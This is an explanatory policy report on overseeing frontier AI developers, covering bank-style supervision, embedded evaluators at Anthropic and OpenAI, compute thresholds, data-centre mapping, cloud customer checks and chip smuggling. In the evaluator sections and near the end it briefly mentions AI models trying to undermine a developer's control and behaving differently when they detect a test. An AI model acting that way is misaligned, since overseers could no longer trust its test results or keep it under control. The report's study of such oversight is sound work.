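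Supervision is expensive, but only a few companies develop frontier AI. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, according to Eisenbach and colleagues (2015) in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. Similar teams for the three leading AI developers would need about 60 people. Recruiting them would be harder than funding their salaries, because the companies want to hire the same experts.

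Two weaknesses would carry over as well. Supervisors who spend years with one company, exercise wide discretion and keep its secrets may come to share its outlook. Wills lists precautions used in banking, including moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised. Supervisors can also know about a problem and still not act, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. This could easily be worse in AI, which has no agreed measure of danger comparable to a bank's capital, so a company could dispute almost any finding.

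Koonin sees "genuine merit" in the bank-examiner model, particularly in examiners' power to require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis. But supervisors have leverage over banks because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. AI developers need none of these and could move abroad. He also warns that documentation requirements can turn into "compliance theater".

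### Supervision by agreement

Some of this already exists without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. He wanted each frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an arrangement that began in October with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They work in Anthropic's offices on company laptops, with roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

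A METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research showed what such access can reveal. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document was less certain. It put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

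But readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the removals make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Bank supervisors resolve this conflict by seeing confidential records themselves and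 keeping them secret, whereas here the public has to trust METR, whose access depends on the company.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

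Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow it to disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

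Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish anything about that model. This is a serious restriction, because internal use is one of the main reasons to have evaluators inside a company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

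OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Several researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz agrees that Altman's promise remains unmet, but welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

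Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Its independence is also doubtful, since METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The terms Anthropic announced a month later answer part of this objection, because an evaluator that can publish without Anthropic's veto can embarrass the company. But METR still cannot order Anthropic to act on a danger it reports.

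### A law for frontier developers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

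Such a law would give evaluators access without an invitation, which is the main thing missing from the current arrangements. The power to block training is more demanding. Its closest precedent among the three industries is the FDA's power to halt a human trial of a new drug. The FDA can usually point to a particular danger to the patients, whereas an AI regulator would often have to predict what a model will be able to do before its training is finished.

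Congress has done little so far. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, but the White House may be unreceptive, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

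The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules its challengers can't afford to follow. Parts of the plan don't fit this charge well. A compulsory wait, for example, would hurt the leaders most because they have the strongest models to deploy. But a large company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new one can, and officials who can block training could use that power to protect the companies they know.

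Aviation offers evidence for both sides. Airlines and aircraft makers lobbied for the safety law of 1926, so industry support does not by itself make a rule bad. But from 1938 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Congress began removing those controls in 1978 but kept safety regulation. New airlines entered the market, and flying continued to get safer.

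## Can a government find out who is developing frontier AI?

Evaluators and supervisors can visit only the companies that officials know about. According to the argument from tracking, many developers will go undetected. Koonin gives the strongest recent version of this argument. He ranks dangerous technologies by how easily outsiders can detect work on them.

Nuclear weapons programmes are among the easiest to detect. They need enrichment plants or reactors, which satellites can photograph, and fissile material, which inspectors can measure. Tests shake the ground and leave radioactive traces in the air. Even so, Iraq, North Korea and Libya each evaded inspectors for a time. Biological weapons programmes are moderately hard to detect. A sophisticated laboratory may be enough to make a weapon, but companies that produce DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and large trials or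 an unexplained vaccination campaign may reveal a programme.

Koonin puts AI at the invisible end, because a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, trained on rented cloud computers. He thinks nobody could distinguish the training run from a weather-forecasting job, and writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice".

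The usual reply is that governments can find frontier developers by the size of their infrastructure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that frontier training needs "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so governments can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. The AI chip supply chain also has fewer manufacturers than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, while each type of sensitive equipment listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, has between 6 and 59.

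Koonin and Belfield have models of very different sizes in mind, and some arithmetic shows how different.

### The size of a training run

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Koonin doesn't say how much text his model would read, but 15 trillion tokens is realistic:

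6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than two-thirds of the EU's threshold and about a sixteenth of California's, so Koonin's developer would escape the duties that begin at either threshold. Meta released a model of about this size, Llama 3 70B, in 2024.

The number of chips a run needs depends on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = total operations ÷ (seconds × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

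A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100s to finish in 90 days. The H100 dates from 2022, but researchers still use it as a unit of measurement. It can do about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This estimate assumes 40% utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network, the total is about 45 megawatts, and cooling would add perhaps 20% to 50%.

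| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koonin's example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 3 MW |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 230 MW |

The largest known training run in a summary by Epoch AI produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. Later runs are probably several times larger, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use for training.

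These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. Most frontier developers probably now train with 8-bit numbers, which would double an H100's speed and halve the number of chips needed. A developer that could wait a year would need only a quarter as many.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, Koonin's example would cost about $9 million, which many companies but few individuals could afford.

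Frontier developers operate on a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to almost 1.5 million H100s. A training run using the whole site, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, would pass California's threshold in about a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s across many sites at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

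Belfield is therefore right about the frontier and Koonin about his own example, but the legal thresholds fall between the two cases. A developer could cross California's threshold with a cluster a small fraction of the size of Colossus 2.

### How many developers exceed the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and 22 more that it could not rule out. The 33 came from 12 developers, which included France's Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and China's ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu as well as the well-known American companies. A regulator could quite easily keep in touch with a dozen companies.

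The number of models above compute thresholds is likely to grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. One company can develop many models, so there will be fewer developers than models. Raising the thresholds would keep the number of regulated models small, but it would exempt models as capable as those that first worried legislators.

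Epoch AI found the 33 models by checking new releases from companies known to have enough chips, the top scores on public tests, and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. This method works because most developers announce their models to attract customers, investors or prestige. It cannot detect a model that a company or government keeps secret.

Outside estimates of training compute are also imprecise. When a developer had not published enough detail, Epoch AI often estimated the compute from the model's test scores. When researchers tested this method on models whose compute they already knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, might therefore be below the EU's threshold. Officials can use outside estimates to decide which companies to question, but they would need the developer's own records to determine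 whether the law applies.

### Finding data centres from above

Large data centres are much harder to keep secret than models. Epoch AI, which has no official powers, had mapped 99 AI data centres by late November 2026. According to its *Methodology*, researchers begin with news reports and company announcements, then search satellite images for the site. When they read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings like ones they had already identified in Indiana. Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

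The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of computing power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A local permit implied almost exactly the same figure. American data centres normally need a permit for the air pollution from their diesel generators, and the application may also name the owner and show how many buildings are planned.

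Estimates of a site's power use can be far off. Epoch AI at first misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and calculated that one building used 1.5 gigawatts, though it was far too small to use that much.

Satellites can also observe countries that would never admit an inspector. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land. The researchers concluded that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because an image showed traces of movement in the cooling fans. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. AI programmes at the frontier have an observable footprint, although Koonin writes that a national AI programme has no "unique observable footprint". A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so foreign governments get plenty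 of warning. However, an image cannot show whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or doing something else.

Epoch AI's map is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are smaller than 100 megawatts, but a 45-megawatt site could handle a training run at California's threshold. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard building, for example, can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

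Even a complete map of AI hardware would not show who is developing frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, often under secret terms. SpaceX trains its own models but also rents out capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates that frontier labs were not using most of the world's AI chips in May 2026. To find out who is training which models, a government has to ask people with direct knowledge of the work.

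### Asking the developers

The simplest method is to make developers identify themselves. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, developers can give notice before training has finished. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can apply the stricter rules to it anyway.

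Companies have been sending information since August 2025, according to the Commission's notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Officials who rely on notification mostly have to take the developer's word for how much compute it uses. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none included an independent technical way to verify reported figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. A large company would still take a considerable risk by hiding a run, since its engineers, accountants and suppliers would all know about it. Notification works much less well for a developer that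 has no business in Europe or thinks nobody is looking.

### Asking the companies that rent out chips

Cloud companies can check some of what developers report, because they already record which chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill them. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, though Meta mostly uses its chips itself.

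Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for these companies in 2023, modelled on the checks banks make. In Ansari's account, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. They would also verify who ultimately owns the customer and what it wants the computing power for.

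By the calculations above, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which no provider could overlook. Koonin's example takes about 4.4 million, so a warning set at 5% of the threshold would catch it if the developer used only one provider. A warning set that low would also flag many customers of no interest to a regulator.

Providers may be able to tell Koonin's training run from a weather forecast, even if it looks ordinary from outside the building. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and how heavily the chips used their memory. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and one error in 20 would produce a lot of false alarms at a large provider.

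The United States came close to requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for these checks, and for reports on large training runs and very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule on the checks in January 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

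The order's reporting thresholds left a gap. Developers had to report a cluster only if it could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. A developer could have completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on 32,000 H100s without having to report the cluster, so officials would have depended on the developer to report the run.

Customer checks miss companies that train in their own data centres, as Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do. A customer can also avoid the checks by renting from a country without such a rule or by splitting a training run among several providers. If each provider sees only its own share, the full run may go unnoticed unless the providers pool their records or report to the same agency.

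### Chip sellers and employees

Sales records would help a government identify AI developers that own their chips. Few firms make advanced AI chips, so a government could ask them for a list of large buyers. Outsiders currently have to estimate sales from financial reports and analysts' figures because sellers often do not disclose exact numbers, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Belfield would also register every advanced chip under a unique number and use random audits to check that each chip is still where its owner says.

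A list of buyers would show who could train a frontier model, but not who is training one. Without the audits, the government would also lose track of chips that the first buyer resold or smuggled abroad, and the list wouldn't show who rents chips.

Employees can reveal things that none of these records show, such as that the company has a powerful model it uses only internally, or that a figure it reported to the regulator is false. Bommasani and colleagues count legal protection for whistleblowers among the main ways to learn more about AI companies. This protection should work best at large developers, where many people know about each training run and some may object. It helps little with a small team in which no one objects, and hardly at all with a secret government programme whose staff would risk prison for speaking out.

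### Who can still hide

A government hardly needs any of this to identify the companies at the frontier, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and the main Chinese developers all announce their models. A newcomer would need hundreds of megawatts of equipment or an enormous cloud contract, and either would be hard to hide from a government that was looking. The argument from tracking therefore fails for this group, at least while frontier training stays so large and concentrated. More efficient methods, or training spread across many small sites, could change that.

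A government is much less certain to detect a developer that trains near the legal thresholds and never releases the model. The developer could use a private site too small to appear on Epoch AI's map, or divide the work among several cloud companies. A government with access to chip sales and cloud records would have a fair chance of finding such a training run on its own territory, but no government has shown that it can find one when the developer is determined to hide it.

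Governments mostly cannot find smaller developers. Koonin's example meets neither threshold, so the developer need not notify anyone, and without required customer checks, the cloud company has no duty to ask questions. People who modify an open-weight model may need far less computing power still. To find them all, a government would have to monitor a large part of the ordinary computing business.

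Locating an AI project in another country does not give a government authority over it. American officials can see the cooling fans running at Horinger, but they cannot require Huawei to tell them what the chips are being used for.

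## Will tracking chips and computing power keep working?

Governments can find frontier developers by tracking chips, because frontier training needs tens of thousands of them. This becomes less effective if developers learn to train dangerous models with much less computing power, or if large numbers of chips go untracked. Both are already happening to some extent.

### Training compute as a measure of risk

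Legislators care about what a model can do, but they use training compute as a proxy because it is easier to measure. An early critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), questioned whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute. It argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore improvements made to a model after training. Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and so had an interest in the outcome. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* called for thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting operations.

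Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts that thresholds are imperfect and not enough on their own, but considers them a key tool when combined with other measures, such as tests of a model's abilities. On this view, officials can use a threshold as a first filter to decide where to look more closely.

A filter's false alarms are tolerable because officials can examine a harmless model and leave it alone. Missing dangerous models is more serious, and a fixed threshold misses more of them as training becomes more efficient.

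### What happens to a fixed threshold

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same performance with less training compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is California's threshold, and efficiency improves threefold a year:

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

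after three years: 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

After two years, a developer could train an equally capable model using far less computing power than California's threshold, though still slightly more than the EU's. After three years, the training run would fall below both. A 90-day run would then need about 1,200 H100s instead of 32,000, and at $2 per chip-hour the cost would drop from about $140 million to about $5 million.

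A fixed compute threshold would still cover the leading companies, because they use efficiency gains to train better models and keep adding compute. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a company that used 10^26 FLOP today would use 2.5 × 10^27 in two years. But the threshold would increasingly miss companies that reproduce the leaders' earlier models.

A compute threshold may occasionally miss a leader too. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the second stage of training and used a smaller model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

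### How fast efficiency is improving

Threefold a year is a fairly conventional estimate of LLM algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three to four times a year, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Other recent estimates vary enormously.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate, about sixtyfold, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a nonprofit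 whose researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 3.9 × 10^25 | 4.9 years |
| 3× (the example above) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone*) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10× (Ho) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
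| 60× (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach measures only the gains from better algorithms, while MIRI tracks the least compute any developer has needed to reach a given level of performance, by any method. A regulator worried about developers catching up with the leaders needs something closer to MIRI's measure, because those developers can also use better data and copy the leaders' methods. But MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for different levels of performance. It also relies on test scores, which can exaggerate progress when developers train their models to do well on the tests.

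Small developers may also benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a developer with little compute cannot count on getting the leaders' efficiency gains later. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers experimented only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23.

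No single estimate in this literature is very reliable, but by all except the lowest, a threshold that legislators set to catch a particular level of ability becomes badly outdated within about two years.

### Lowering or raising the number

In the threefold example, California would have to cut its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP within three years to keep covering models as capable as those that needed 10^26 FLOP when its law took effect. The law would then cover Koonin's $9 million model, so the state would have far more developers to supervise and would impose duties meant for frontier developers on firms far behind them.

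The number of covered models is growing fast even at current thresholds, which puts pressure on governments to raise them. Ansari reports that one group of researchers has recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. The AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but gives no formula for doing so.

Raising the threshold would exempt more capable models. Grok 4, the largest known training run as of July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer could match it in December 2026 with about 10^26 FLOP, so a European threshold at that level would exempt models nearly as capable. If the threshold rose fivefold a year to keep pace with the leading developers, the threefold efficiency gain would mean that the "effective" compute allowed under it grew 15-fold a year.

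Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the purpose of the law. A government that wants to monitor the leading developers can let the threshold rise, but one that wants to control a fixed level of danger has to keep lowering it, and it will eventually cover too many developers to supervise. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests measuring effective compute, which is the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. In principle, this would keep the threshold from eroding as efficiency improves, but officials would need to know the efficiency gain, and published estimates range from 1.6 to 60.

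### Ability that training compute does not count

A developer or customer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or work alongside other copies of itself. All of this uses computing power during inference, when the model is answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could use more computing power on each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American one counts the computing power used for inference.

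*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the gains from extra inference compute level off unless researchers put a lot of work into extending them, so a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount. A user who needs that much computing power may need a large data centre, which a government could already be monitoring.

Adding inference to the legal threshold would be awkward because the total depends on how someone uses the model, so the same model could be under the limit for one customer and over it for another. Cloud companies could look for heavy or suspicious use, and Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible tools for overseeing inference use technology already in commercial use. But these tools mostly depend on the company's cooperation, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on customers' privacy far more than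 counting the chips in a training run.

Caputo (2025) described a broader problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Lawmakers had assumed that progress would come from ever larger runs in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Caputo thought this stage might be reaching its limits, and that if it did, many more companies would probably produce frontier models by other routes. GPT-5 is consistent with the first stage reaching its limits, but the spread to many more companies has not happened so far, since three companies still lead the field.

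Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. If the law counts only the compute used to train the small model, that model can fall far below a threshold that the original exceeded. Counting the larger model's training compute as well would cover the small model, but it would also cover every modest business tool distilled from a frontier model.

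### Tracking the chips themselves

If training a dangerous model takes fewer operations, governments have to track smaller groups of chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that tracking chips would fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. That is far from possible today, but Barnett considers efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method.

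Rahman's modelling, which extrapolates from much smaller experiments, suggests that a developer could escape registration by spreading its training over many small sites, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. Rahman favours a combination of countermeasures:

- A chip registry like the one Belfield proposed would be highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, in Rahman's assessment, if officials could also check the chips' location.
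- Whistleblower programmes would pay and protect insiders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill to apply the same idea to illegal chip exports. Rahman expects such programmes to work well against companies but poorly against foreign governments, whose employees are hard to reach and protect.
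- Short-notice inspections would let officials visit a suspected site before anyone could clear it. The United States and Russia have used them to check each other's nuclear forces. Rahman rates them moderately effective, partly because evidence from one site can expose the rest of an operation.

A registry would start with a large gap in its records, though, because companies sold millions of chips before any registry existed. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track because very few factories make them.

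### The test of export controls

American export controls offer the best evidence on how well a government can track chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Ansari notes in the April taxonomy that the controls depend on knowing where a chip goes after its first sale but provide no way to find out.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the central estimate, these chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. A single developer that owned them all could have carried out about 20 training runs at California's threshold at the same time.

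Two earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, put the total for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The agreement is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

The firmest evidence of smuggling comes from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. To estimate the total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and put it somewhere between 10% and 80%. As a separate clue, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only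 $0.6 billion worth to China.

Prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, although the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. A smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s, ended in a plea deal. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can often reconstruct earlier shipments, so they may learn where many chips went, but by then the buyer may have been training models on them for a year.

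The controls have clearly failed to keep restricted chips out of China. They may still have reduced China's computing power considerably, because they also restrict the equipment and memory that Chinese companies need to make their own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. It also expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance through 2030. Governments seem better at controlling the few companies that supply chipmakers than at tracking finished chips around the world.

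China also gets American chips legally, because the US government allows some sales. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled by the end of 2025. Chinese companies can also generally rent chips legally in other countries.

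Congress may soon tighten the rules. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed, approved adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. China's government had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

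### Chips that report where they are

Another of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are after their sale. The draft allows inspections of the buildings that house the chips, statements by the companies that own them, or signals from the chips.

The last method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even light could not make a longer round trip in that time. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested, but officials could still investigate if many chips stopped replying.

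In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

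Even a working system would miss many chips already in use because they lack the necessary firmware, and it would show only where a chip is. To learn what a chip is doing, governments would need something like a tamper-resistant meter that counts its operations. The H100 already has operation counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and a hostile owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, chip production may be less concentrated, and efficiency gains would have cut the compute needed for any given ability many times over.

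### Other ways to decide whom the law covers

A legislature could base duties on something other than compute. Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging each option by when officials can determine it, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on the first test because developers budget for it in advance and so know before training starts whether the law will apply.

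A model's measured capability is closest to what legislators care about. To use it, officials would need agreed tests, enough access to repeat them, and confidence that the model had not behaved differently because it detected the test. The results also come after training, too late to trigger duties about how the developer selects data or protects the model during training.

Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because AI companies can be small relative to their influence. Their main example is China's DeepSeek. The same measures would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The spending test proposed by Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid covering those companies by counting only research and development on general-purpose AI. To apply it, officials would need accounts that separate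 this spending from a company's other spending, which could be difficult at a conglomerate or a foreign firm.

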